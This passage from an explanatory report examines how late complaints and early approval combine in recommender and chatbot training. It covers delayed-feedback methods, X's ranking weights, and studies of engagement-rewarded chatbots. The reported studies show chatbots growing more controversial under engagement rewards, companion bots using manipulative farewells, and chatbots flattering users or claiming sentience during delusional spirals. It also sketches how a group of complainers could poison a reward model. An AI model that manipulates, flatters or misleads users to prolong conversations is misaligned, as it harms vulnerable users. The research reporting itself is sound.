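| Updated daily, after waiting for final labels | 74.8% |
| Ktena and colleagues' conversion of predictions | 75.3% |
| Yang and colleagues' weights | 75.5% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 75.5% |
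| TESLA | 75.9% |
| Final labels available at once | 76.4% |

The last row can't be achieved in practice, but it shows how much there was to gain. TESLA closed 81% of the gap between the first row and the last, while the best earlier method closed 69%. The differences look small, but Yang and colleagues say that even 0.1 points can matter commercially at this level.

Very little of TESLA's advantage came from correcting the refund labels. A version with two separate networks, no wait for refunds and no refund weights ranked 75.46% of pairs correctly. Adding the 15-minute wait raised this to 75.53%, and adding the weights raised it to 75.55%. Letting the networks share some of what they learned raised it to 75.79%, and adding the ranking goal raised it to 75.88%. One likely reason the weights helped so little is that most refunds in the dataset come quickly, which leaves few wrong labels to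 correct. Ranking accuracy is also a poor test of the weights, because the direct model's 24% overestimate barely affected it. The main comparison doesn't give the equivalent figure for TESLA.

Waiting more than about 15 minutes for refunds made the predictions worse, and the longest waits, of up to six hours, could make them worse than not waiting at all. Most refunds come early, so each extra hour catches only a few more. But the pipeline holds back every purchase that hasn't yet led to a refund, so the model learns later what people are buying. Purchase and refund rates on Taobao change within a single day, and purchases drop sharply after midnight, so old data quickly become less useful.

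When the researchers extended the three-day limit for refunds to five and then seven days, TESLA continued to outperform Yang and colleagues' method. That is encouraging, but a week is short compared with the time it can take to discover that advice was bad.

### Updating a trained model after a label changes

Adding a corrected example teaches the model the new label but doesn't remove what it learned from the old one. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the old label's effect helps. Its model predicts the total amount a Taobao customer spends in the week after clicking an advert. Only about 40% of that total comes immediately, and any later purchase adds to it. The model first trains on an estimate of the final total, then trains again on the real figure when the week is over.

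The second round of training raised ranking accuracy from 81.8% to 82.4%. Adding an "unlearning" step, which pushes the model away from the last estimate it trained on, left ranking accuracy unchanged and improved two other measures only slightly. In this case, training on the correct label was nearly enough. But the first label was already a reasonable estimate of the final one, whereas a thumbs-up for a harmful reply can be the opposite of the final label.

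Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, instead estimate what the model would have looked like if the label had been right all along. An *influence function* is a formula for how much a trained model would change if one of its training examples changed. For a model trained on n examples, the adjustment to its parameters (the numbers that training sets) is approximately

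change = (1/n) · H⁻¹ · (g_old − g_new)

The gradients g_old and g_new describe how the example's loss changes with each parameter under the old and the new label. Their difference gives the direction in which the correction pulls the model. The matrix H describes how sharply the average loss over all examples curves around the current parameters. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of H limits the adjustment in directions where changing the parameters would sharply increase the loss on the other examples.

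Suppose a model's only parameter is the average complaint rate. After 100 conversations and 10 complaints, the parameter is 0.10. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and each gradient is the parameter minus the label. When one label changes from 0 to 1, its gradient changes from 0.10 to −0.90. Subtracting the new gradient from the old gives 1, and dividing by 100 gives a change of 0.01. The parameter becomes 0.11, exactly what retraining would give. For a neural network, the answer is only approximate, and H is far too large to invert directly. Ding and colleagues recast the calculation as an optimisation problem that they can solve with small batches of data.

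They tested this on 3 million Criteo clicks, correcting the labels of customers who bought something in the days after training ended. The update took 14.8 seconds, compared with 1,351 seconds to train the original model. Across four types of neural network, the update produced on average about 85% of the improvement in ranking accuracy that full retraining would have given.

Ding and colleagues tested only labels that changed from no purchase to purchase. The formula also works in the other direction, so a company could in principle use it to correct a model when a complaint changes a reply's label from approved to harmful. The company would have to keep its full training set, including users' conversations, for as long as it wanted to make corrections. The approximation is most accurate for small changes, and Ding and colleagues cite earlier work that found influence functions unreliable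 in deep networks.

A company that corrected a chatbot's reward model would also have to retrain the chatbot on the new model's scores, because the chatbot has already trained on the old one's.

### Would this work for harm reports?

None of these studies used harm reports, and several of their results depend on features of advertising that harm reports don't share.

Waiting 15 minutes before training on a label works for purchases and refunds because many arrive that quickly and because shopping habits change by the hour. If complaints take a week on average, with exponential delays, a 15-minute wait would catch about 0.15% of them. A longer wait would probably also put the model less out of date than it would in shopping, since the kinds of advice that damage a friendship are unlikely to change within a few days. A company could update its predictions of what users like every day and train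 a separate model of harm on conversations that are several months old. The harm model would then be least reliable for kinds of reply that the chatbot has only recently started to give.

Harm reports are also much rarer than purchases. In the Criteo data, 23% of clicks led to a purchase, whereas Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations. At rates like that, the weights make almost no difference. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a report and every conversation enters the stream immediately, reports form 0.0999% of the stream instead of 0.1%. The weights correct only that small gap, and the early estimate is still far too low until the reports arrive. The company would need a method that allows for the missing reports in advance, and such methods depend most heavily on the delay curve.

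A chatbot company would struggle to estimate the curve of how long complaints take to arrive. Criteo's data contain 3.6 million purchases, enough to learn how delays vary between products. A company with a few hundred complaints could measure an average delay, but not how it differs between medical, legal and family advice. The curve may also change. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that methods that correct for delay often assume the delay pattern is the same in the training data and in later use. If the company made its complaint form easier to find, people would complain sooner, and a model using the old curve would overestimate harm.

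Luo and colleagues' case for separate models carries over better. A company that gave one label to users who disliked a reply at once and users who approved it and later complained would make the same mistake as the direct model. But it couldn't simply copy the net conversion formula. Only buyers can ask for a refund, while a user can report harm without ever having given a thumbs-up. The harm model should therefore learn from all conversations, not just the approved ones. (How many points a complaint should then cost is a separate decision.)

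TESLA gives more weight to quick events, which would be a bad choice for harm reports. A fast purchase may well be a clearer signal than a slow one, but a complaint that takes two months to arrive is no less serious than one that takes two minutes. Giving quick complaints more weight would make the model worst at recognising slow harms, which are already the most likely to be missing from its data.

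Advertising researchers can also check their corrections by comparing the predictions with actual purchases, nearly all of which they know after a few weeks. A chatbot company never gets a complete list of the users it harmed. Suppose a reply harms 20% of users and 40% of those eventually complain, so that h is 0.08. Reports then form 0.08/1.08 = 7.4% of a stream that doesn't wait, and the formula b/(1 − b) correctly turns this into 8%. The final number of complaints would match that figure, although the true rate of harm is 20%.

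Dividing by the reporting rate would give the right answer (0.08/0.4 = 0.2), but the company would have to estimate that rate from a random survey of users, separately for each kind of reply. Suppose one reply harms 10% of users and 80% of them complain, while another harms 20% and only 20% of them complain. The complaint rates are then 8% and 4%, and dividing both by the same average reporting rate would still make the more harmful reply look half as harmful as the other.

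## How should a click and a later complaint about the same item be combined?

Once the company has matched the woman's complaint to the right reply, it has to combine the complaint and her thumbs-up into one training signal. A social network has the same problem when someone clicks on a post and then reports it.

The company could add the two signals with different weights, or let the complaint cancel the thumbs-up. It could also treat both as imperfect evidence of whether the reply was any good to her, which it can't observe.

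If a thumbs-up adds 1 point and a complaint subtracts 5, a weighted sum gives the angry draft −4. If the complaint overrides the thumbs-up, the draft gets −5. The choice matters more when the penalty is small. With a penalty of half a point, the weighted sum would be +0.5, so the company would still be rewarding the draft after learning that it did damage.

### How many likes does a report cancel on X?

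The social network X, formerly Twitter, ranks its main feed with a weighted sum and has published the weights. For each post a viewer might see, a model predicts the chance that the viewer will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The ranking code multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, counts about 60 such predictions.

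In 2023, Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave a report a weight of −369 and milder negative feedback −74, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. helloai's *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm* lists a weight of +75 for a reply that the post's author responds to. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* equates such a reply with 75 retweets and a like with half a retweet, so a retweet had a weight of 1 and a like 0.5. By these weights, one report cancelled 369/0.5 = 738 likes.

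These numbers change often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that Twitter kept the weights outside the main code for that reason, and had already revised the published file once by the time he wrote. In May 2026, X published the code of a rebuilt system that had dropped most of the old hand-written rules. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a report now has a weight of −234, which lowers the ratio between them to 468. A reply has a weight of 5, and copying a post's link has a weight of 20.

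The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has received. JOPR points out that the claim people soon began repeating, that "one report cancels out 468 likes", is therefore wrong. If the viewer is certain to like a post, that adds 0.5 to the score, and a 1 in 468 chance of a report (about 0.21%) cancels it. If the chance of a like is 10%, a 1 in 4,680 chance of a report is enough.

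The ratio is also a poor guide to how serious X considers a report. According to a comment in the code, the weights allow for how common each action is. If viewers like 2% of the posts they see and report one in 25,000, likes add 0.010 to the average score and reports subtract 0.009. At these rates, a weight of −234 makes reports count only about as much as likes. For the same reason, the fall from 738 to 468 doesn't show that X takes reports less seriously than it did, because a new model may predict reports at different rates.

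### A large penalty on a small prediction

The model learns the chance of a report from past data, so late reports make it too low. Suppose viewers have a 20% chance of liking a post, a 2% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of eventually reporting it. With X's weights, the score should be

0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 − 234 × 0.002 = −0.268

X's code maps negative totals to a narrow band just above zero, so a post with a negative total ranks below every post with a non-negative one. Hardly anybody would see this post. But if only 10% of the reports had arrived when X trained the model, the predicted chance of a report would be 0.02%, the score would be +0.153, and the post would rank among ordinary posts.

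With 90% of the reports missing, a weight of −234 has the effect of −23.4. X could multiply the weight by ten to compensate, but that would penalize posts that people report quickly far too harshly. A post with a true report chance of 0.02% and no missing reports would receive the same penalty as a post with a true chance of 0.2% and 90% of its reports missing. If no reports have arrived, the predicted chance is close to zero, and even a huge weight adds little penalty. X therefore has to correct the prediction for delay before it chooses the weight.

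Many reports on X probably come within seconds, so the error would mainly affect posts whose harm takes time to appear, such as those recommending a fraudulent investment.

### Letting the complaint win

Platforms already let a complaint override other signals for the person who made it. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an unofficial analysis of the 2023 code, describes a one-click complaint that cuts the scores of all an author's posts to a fifth of their normal value in that user's feed. The penalty fades evenly over 140 days. Pressing "Show Less" on Facebook temporarily lowers the ranking of a short video and others like it, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023). Both penalties expire, which makes sense for matters of taste because tastes change.

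One clear advantage of an override over a sum is that early approval can't outweigh a later complaint. If a video app gave a point for every minute watched and subtracted 5 for a report, 30 minutes of viewing followed by a report would score +25 with a sum. With an override, the score would be −5 however long the person had watched.

However, overriding the click doesn't settle how much the complaint should count against other people's approval. Suppose 10,000 people see a video, 3,000 like it, and 20 of those later report it. If each report only changes a 1 to a 0, the video's average falls from 30% to 29.8%, which will hardly affect training. To make the reports matter, the company has to give them a negative value, which means choosing a weight again.

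The recommender could instead apply the override to the whole video and stop recommending it to anyone after 20 reports. That makes sense if the video promotes a scam, but if it is a joke that 20 people found tasteless, those 20 have decided what the other 9,980 can see.

### "See less often" as an anchor

The third approach avoids choosing a separate weight for every action by estimating, from everything the user did, the chance that they valued the item. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) applied it to notifications in which Twitter suggested a tweet. The paper represented value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if not.

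To connect V to the data, they picked one action as an *anchor*, meaning an action whose relation to value they were willing to assume. They chose the "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. The method also needs three more general assumptions:

1. Whatever else users have done, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they valued the notification.
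2. Pressing the button doesn't cause any of the other actions in the model.
3. Once a user has pressed the button, knowing whether they first clicked on or opened the notification gives no further information about its value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Twitter's algorithm sends a million notifications and users click on 100,000 of them, or 10%. Milli and colleagues assumed that half of the algorithm's notifications have value and that none of the notifications Twitter sent at random do. If users click on 6% of the random notifications, then they also click on 6% of the algorithm's 500,000 worthless ones, or 30,000. The other 70,000 clicks are on notifications that users value, so a clicked notification has a 70% chance of having value.

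Suppose 1,200 of the people who clicked also press "See less often". By assumption, they are all among the 30,000 who were disappointed, so 4% of disappointed clickers press the button. Suppose also that 10,000 of the clickers reply to the tweet, and 28 of these press the button. At that rate, about 700 of the repliers must have been disappointed (28/0.04). The other 9,300 got value from the tweet, so the chance of value given a click and a reply is 93%.

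Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of notifications. They also tried a version in which clicking on or opening a notification had no effect of its own on whether users pressed the button:

| What the user did | Chance of value if clicking doesn't affect the button | Chance of value in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0% | 0% |
| Clicked on the notification | 32% | 65% |
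| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video in the tweet | 25% | 77% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 32% | 84% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 25% | 95% |

The starting assumption was a 50% chance of value, so the simpler version counts most of these actions as bad signs. It wrongly fails to account for people often clicking on an item to find out what it is, and only then rejecting it. A click before a complaint may therefore be no evidence of approval, and the full model accounts for this.

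It can also learn from combinations of actions. Spending a long time in the app suggested a 91% chance of value if the user had opened it through the notification, but only 64% if they had clicked on the notification while already there. A weighted sum with one fixed weight for time in the app would miss this difference.

When a click and a complaint conflict, though, the method gives the same result as letting the complaint override the click. Milli and colleagues set the chance that a user values an item to zero after the user selects "See less often", so nothing else the user did can raise it. The method does improve the estimates for everyone who didn't complain, because it uses some users' complaints to work out how strongly other users' clicks indicate value.

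The method is therefore less sensitive to missing complaints than a weighted sum. If half of the button presses in the example went missing at random, the counts would fall from 1,200 to 600 and from 28 to 14. The estimated share of disappointed clickers who press the button would fall to 2%, and 14/0.02 is still 700. But if half of the repliers' presses were late and everyone else's arrived on time, the method would raise the value of a reply from 93% to about 96%. Flattery could cause this error, since the people who respond to it most warmly may be the slowest to notice a problem.

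The estimates depend on doubtful assumptions. Some people must value some random notifications, but the 70% for a click in the example comes entirely from assuming that nobody does. Milli and colleagues describe this part of the method as a heuristic to use with care. They also warn against using likes as an anchor, because people use likes to bookmark tweets or to end conversations. "See less often" has a similar weakness, because somebody may enjoy a tweet and still want fewer notifications.

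The evidence that the method works is also limited. Milli and colleagues changed the model because an earlier version's results did not look sensible, then judged the new version by the same standard. They did not report a live trial. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, which would be a much stronger test.

### Do people see less of what they reject?

Many recommenders learn to predict the next item that a user will engage with, a goal that may not account for dislikes. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, a 2023 paper from Google, adds a loss for items that the user rejected. When a user engages with an item, the usual training loss is −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives the item. The loss for a rejected item is −log(1 − p), which is small when p is low and grows quickly as p approaches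 1. The researchers tested the change in live experiments and used simulations to compare recommendations after different user actions. The new loss made the system respond more strongly to negative feedback.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested from the outside how well YouTube responds to negative feedback. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* draws on data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* describes how the button sent YouTube different signals for different participants, such as a dislike or "not interested", and sent nothing for a control group. Because participants didn't choose which signal they sent, differences in what they saw afterwards should come from the signal itself.

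YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button worked best, at 43% effective, according to Fortune (2022). Disliking a video was 12% effective and "not interested" 11%. YouTube objected that the method ignored how its controls work. That may explain some of the result, because a company can reasonably treat a dislike as an opinion of one video, while the participants were trying to stop recommendations. But people who dislike a video in order to see fewer like it will mostly not get that result.

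Companies' own trials have found small improvements from using negative feedback. *USM* (2024) describes a TikTok model that predicts how users would answer surveys about bad experiences, correcting for who answers and which videos they were shown. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. The share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate also fell, by 2.06%, which makes a real improvement more likely, since a fall in reports alone could just mean that fewer people bothered to report.

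Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trained a model on weaker signs of dislike, such as leaving a video after a glance (*Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, 2023). In their online test, people used the "reduce similar videos" button 0.25% less and engagement rose slightly, so the company didn't have to trade engagement against complaints there. However, these complaints were about unwanted videos, and the results may not carry over to content that people enjoy at first and regret later.

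### Asking people directly

Meta has tried to rely less on clicks by asking people what they think of videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on survey answers, which now helps to rank Facebook's short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks randomly chosen viewers in the feed to answer "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale.

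Meta found that when its earlier signals, such as likes and watch time, indicated one of these interests, they were right only 48.3% of the time. *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) gives a figure of 63.2% for the new model, while Social Media Today reports more than 70%, possibly for a different measure. Meta also says the change increased engagement, retention and satisfaction.

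Random surveys also reach people who would never complain, but Meta asks them about their interests and wants an answer straight away. Someone with an eating disorder might truthfully say that a crash-diet video matches her interests. To learn about harm, Meta would have to ask a different question, probably later.

### Frequent complainers and organised campaigns

A small number of people can strongly influence complaint data. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), about 60% of 7,601 users reported at most one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, while 3.9% reported at least one in 100. If these rates reflect people's temperaments, a video shown mainly to the second group would collect at least ten times as many reports as an equally annoying video shown to the first.

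X's formula handles part of this problem by predicting each viewer's chance of reporting a post. A person who reports every joke about football will see fewer of them, and other people's feeds need not change. This works well for differences in taste, but it can backfire when the harm depends on the viewer not noticing it. The formula would predict the fewest reports of a conspiracy video from the people most inclined to believe it, and so would rank the video highest for them.

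Serious harm to a minority of users can outweigh the majority's enjoyment. Suppose 9,980 people each gain one unit of enjoyment from a video and 20 are harmed. If each harm is as bad as 100 units of enjoyment is good, the total harm is 2,000 and the video does more good than harm. If each is as bad as 1,000 units, the total harm is 20,000 and the company should remove the video. The company can use its data to estimate how many people are in each group, but not to decide how much enjoyment would outweigh a harm such as a ruined friendship.

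Complaints can also be dishonest. A group that dislikes an author may agree to report all of her posts, and any rule that removes a post after a fixed number of reports lets the group take them down. JOPR notes that X's published formula doesn't subtract anything for each report, so a campaign can't lower a post's score that way. Coordinated reports could still affect the data X trains its model on, or its separate moderation systems. Narayanan acknowledges that publishing the formula may help people game it, but argues that platforms can detect such attempts and adjust their systems.

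A company can make organised reporting campaigns harder by giving less weight to reports from people who reach a post through a shared link and report it within minutes of each other. It can also compare complaints with the results of a random survey, because an organised group can't choose who receives it. Chatbot conversations are usually private, so attackers can't all report a reply that somebody else received. But they could start their own conversations and complain about the replies, and a reward model trained on those complaints might then give lower scores to similar replies for everyone.

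### When both signals are sincere

Even with honest users and complete data, a click and a complaint can conflict because they reflect different things. A person may click on a post only because she is curious, then complain because she wishes she had never seen it, so both signals can be accurate.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, analyses this kind of conflict with a mathematical model. In the model, each user has an impulsive side, which may keep scrolling because the next item is tempting, and a reflective side, which weighs the value of staying against other uses of the time. The platform can measure only how long the user stays, and a change to the content that increases this time may leave the user better or worse off. Engagement can even rise steadily until the reflective side decides that the platform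 as a whole isn't worth the time, and the user quits.

If this is right, no single weight for clicks or viewing time will suit all content, because an extra minute of viewing can be a good sign for a documentary but a bad one for celebrity gossip. Complaints and surveys can help distinguish these cases, but complaints don't always reflect considered judgment, since people also report posts in a flash of anger at an opinion they dislike.

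The woman's two ratings may also measure different things. On Monday evening she was probably judging whether the chatbot had written what she asked for, and it had. A week later she was judging whether the message had been good for her. A single score of −4 would penalise the chatbot for following her instructions and writing fluently as well as for making the quarrel worse. A separate model of harm, which would already help with late complaints, would also let the company keep the good writing while changing how the chatbot responds when someone asks for a harsher last line.

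## What do chatbots learn when continued conversation is the reward?

A company can usually tell within minutes whether a user has sent another message, and it doesn't have to ask anyone for a rating. An early test of this signal as a reward used conversations with BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot that Meta put online in 2022. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) labelled 3.1 million BlenderBot replies by what the user did next. The simplest rule gave a reply a 1 if the user answered it and a 0 if the conversation ended. Another rule required an answer of at least 20 words, and another used software that detects emotions in text, giving a 1 only if the answer sounded joyful and had at least five words.

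For each rule, they trained a classifier to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. The user's answer supplied the label but was not part of the input, so the classifier could score replies before users saw them. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. This method changes which replies users see without retraining the chatbot.

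Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged 200 replies of each kind for controversial or unfriendly content:

| How the reply was chosen | Lead over ordinary replies in human preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot reply | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most likely to get any answer | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
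| Most likely to get an answer of 20 words or more | +12 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Most likely to get a joyful answer | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that were likely to get an answer made BlenderBot more controversial, and people did not like the results any better. Pang and colleagues suggest that these replies may have provoked users into responding one more time. The classifier that predicted whether users would answer already gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, which left little room for higher scores. When almost any reply will get an answer, a provocative remark may be enough to put one of the 20 candidates ahead of the rest.

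The researchers didn't test whether the differences in behaviour could be due to chance. With 200 replies of each kind, the rise in unfriendliness could easily be due to chance, and the rise in controversy is borderline. But 24.5% of the replies chosen to get any answer were controversial, compared with 8.5% of those chosen to get a joyful one, and that gap is much too wide to be due to chance.

People clearly preferred the chatbot replies chosen to draw long answers, but GPT-3.5 rated as many of them unfriendly as when the classifier aimed for any answer at all. A company that relies on preference tests could miss this problem. Pang and colleagues point out that a long answer can be a tirade against the chatbot.

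Rewarding joy avoided this problem but has other drawbacks. A chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice. A user's joyful response isn't evidence that the chatbot's reply was harmless, since flattery or support for a false belief can also delight people.

### Chai's engagement tests

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used continued conversation as the reward signal for choosing replies to its customers. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies for each turn, and a reward model picked one.

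The company compared three reward models with no reward model at all. One predicted whether the user would carry on the conversation. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new version, and a third predicted whether both would happen. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for 30 days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
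|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, so conversation length was a poor guide even to Chai's own commercial goal. A request for a new version of a reply is a mild complaint, and taking these requests into account more than doubled the gain in retention. Length also depends on more than the quality of replies. When the company slowed its chatbot by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter.

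Retention after 30 days is a later signal than a message sent after a minute, and in that respect a better one. But a user who returns every day because she enjoys the app and one who returns because she can't stop would both count as successes. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, requests for new versions, star ratings and retention. They did not report complaints or users' wellbeing, or check whether the selected replies were more controversial or unfriendly, as BlenderBot's had been. Their results show that selecting replies for engagement can keep users, but not whether it harms them.

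### Chat logs from people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who, according to the users or their families, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came through a support group. One of the users died by suicide. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious.

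The logs contain 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI model check each one for 28 features, including romantic interest and claims that the chatbot was sentient. On a sample of 560 judgments, the model agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time. For each message, the researchers counted how many more followed in the same conversation. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. It was also longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient or told users their ideas had grand significance.

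A reward based on conversation length could pick up this pattern even if romance doesn't cause long conversations, because a reward model learns which replies tend to precede high scores. Suppose a company gives each reply one point for every message that follows it. If ordinary replies are followed by 40 messages on average and romantic ones by 80, the reward model will learn to score romantic replies about twice as high. Training the chatbot on those scores would make it more romantic. If romance does keep people talking, conversations would then get longer, and the company might take this as proof that its reward was working.

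The study can't show whether romance keeps people talking. The researchers controlled for each message's relative position in its conversation. Halfway through, a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, while a 100-message conversation has 50. The result is therefore close to a finding that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romance may lengthen conversations, or people may become romantic because they have been talking for hours. Users who are already attached to the chatbot might also be both more romantic and more likely to keep talking.

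The pattern may also not hold for most users. The study had no comparison group of people who talked to chatbots about love and were not harmed. Many people might also leave immediately if a chatbot declared its love for them.

The logs also don't show that any company rewarded its chatbot for long conversations. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often say they don't optimise for time spent. The behaviour could have come from other kinds of training or from the users' own requests. In one log, a user had the chatbot play a character from a screenplay they were writing, and fell in love with the character after it produced love letters.

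The logs show that whether a conversation continues can be a poor sign of harm. They contain 4,761 conversations and, if about half the messages came from the chatbots, around 196,000 chatbot replies. Under the simplest BlenderBot rule, only the last reply in each conversation would count as bad, so about 98% of the replies would count as good. One user exchanged 121,415 messages with a chatbot over 583 days, and nearly every chatbot reply would have earned a reward long before the researchers received the log.

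### Why people send another message

People also keep talking when they are trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, asked 1,161 US adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with one of six scripted messages, chosen at random. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a polite farewell, 3.60 after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, and 1.59 after it pretended to grab them by the arm.

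The other three scripts, which included begging the user to stay, also led to more messages than the polite farewell. A system rewarded for each further message would therefore rank the polite farewell last of the six.

Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain why all five manipulative scripts drew more messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers measured these emotions afterwards and did not assign them at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence that the scripts drew more messages. They also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they replied politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. One wrote "You can't stop me", and a system that counted replies would record that as approval.

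In another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. Here, too, an early signal conflicts with a later one, although the researchers measured people's intentions and didn't observe whether they left.

Similar messages are common in real products. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye on six companion apps. On five of them, between 13.5% (Chai's app) and 59% of the responses were manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative responses. The audit doesn't show whether training, the company's instructions or the script for a particular character caused the manipulation. It took place long after Chai's 2023 experiments, so it is little evidence of their effects.

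People who depend on a chatbot also keep sending it messages. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which emotional reliance on a chatbot and continued use sustain each other. If continued conversation were the reward, such users would count as successes, including those in Kirk and colleagues' trial who grew more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less.

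A user leaving the conversation is as ambiguous a signal as a user staying. Suppose the chatbot had advised the woman with the angry brother to phone him the next morning, and she had closed the app and done so. The simplest BlenderBot rule would give that advice a 0 because she didn't reply. It would give the angry draft a 1 because she came back to ask for a harsher last line. The rule is particularly unsuitable for chatbots that give advice, because it penalises any answer good enough to end the conversation.

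### Training on what the follow-up says

The content of a follow-up message is much more informative than the fact that it was sent, and newer methods try to use it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no answer, receives a full sentence and repeats the request. A model that is shown the complaint can often produce the answer it should have given, and the method trains it to give that answer the first time. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also describes training on users' follow-ups, and proposes that a deployed model keep updating on its own conversations. Such a model would learn from each conversation well before any late harm report arrived.

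The first difficulty is that most follow-ups don't clearly express an opinion. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. To get more positive examples, the researchers counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of approval. That is often reasonable, but it brings back some of the ambiguity of rewarding the chatbot for any reply from the user.

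Even so, the reward model trained on 186,000 of these reactions did about as well on standard tests as models trained on paid raters' comparisons, and better on some tests of factual accuracy. Users who point out mistakes evidently provide useful data when they can see the mistake.

Their complaints can also be wrong. Some users objected when the chatbot had correctly refused a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues found and fixed about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the data. When they left these labels uncorrected, the reward model's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72% to 97%, which suggests the model had learned to give refusals lower scores in general. Since a few hundred early complaints could make the model much less safe, a few hundred well-chosen harm reports might also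 be valuable, if they concerned a kind of reply that was otherwise rare in the data.

Praise has a similar problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) found that the requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage them to go further.

It is also hard to tell which messages are feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, and more than half of those messages contained feedback. Some of the conversations also came from WildChat, so the difference from Peng and colleagues' 18% probably has a lot to do with how each study defined feedback. Liu and colleagues counted a rephrased request or a request for missing information as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues called a message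 neutral unless there was strong evidence otherwise.

Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in these conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the messages that contained it. Training on the feedback GPT-4o-mini had identified, by rewarding replies that drew praise and penalising those that drew complaints, improved one small chatbot but made another worse on a set of difficult questions.

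The researchers then tried to use the content of the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that users had disliked, either with the complaint or from the original request alone, and trained chatbots on the rewrites. Including the complaint improved results in three of four comparisons on short questions but worsened them in all four on harder ones. They suggest the results may have worsened because chatbots trained to guess at unstated wishes follow detailed instructions less closely.

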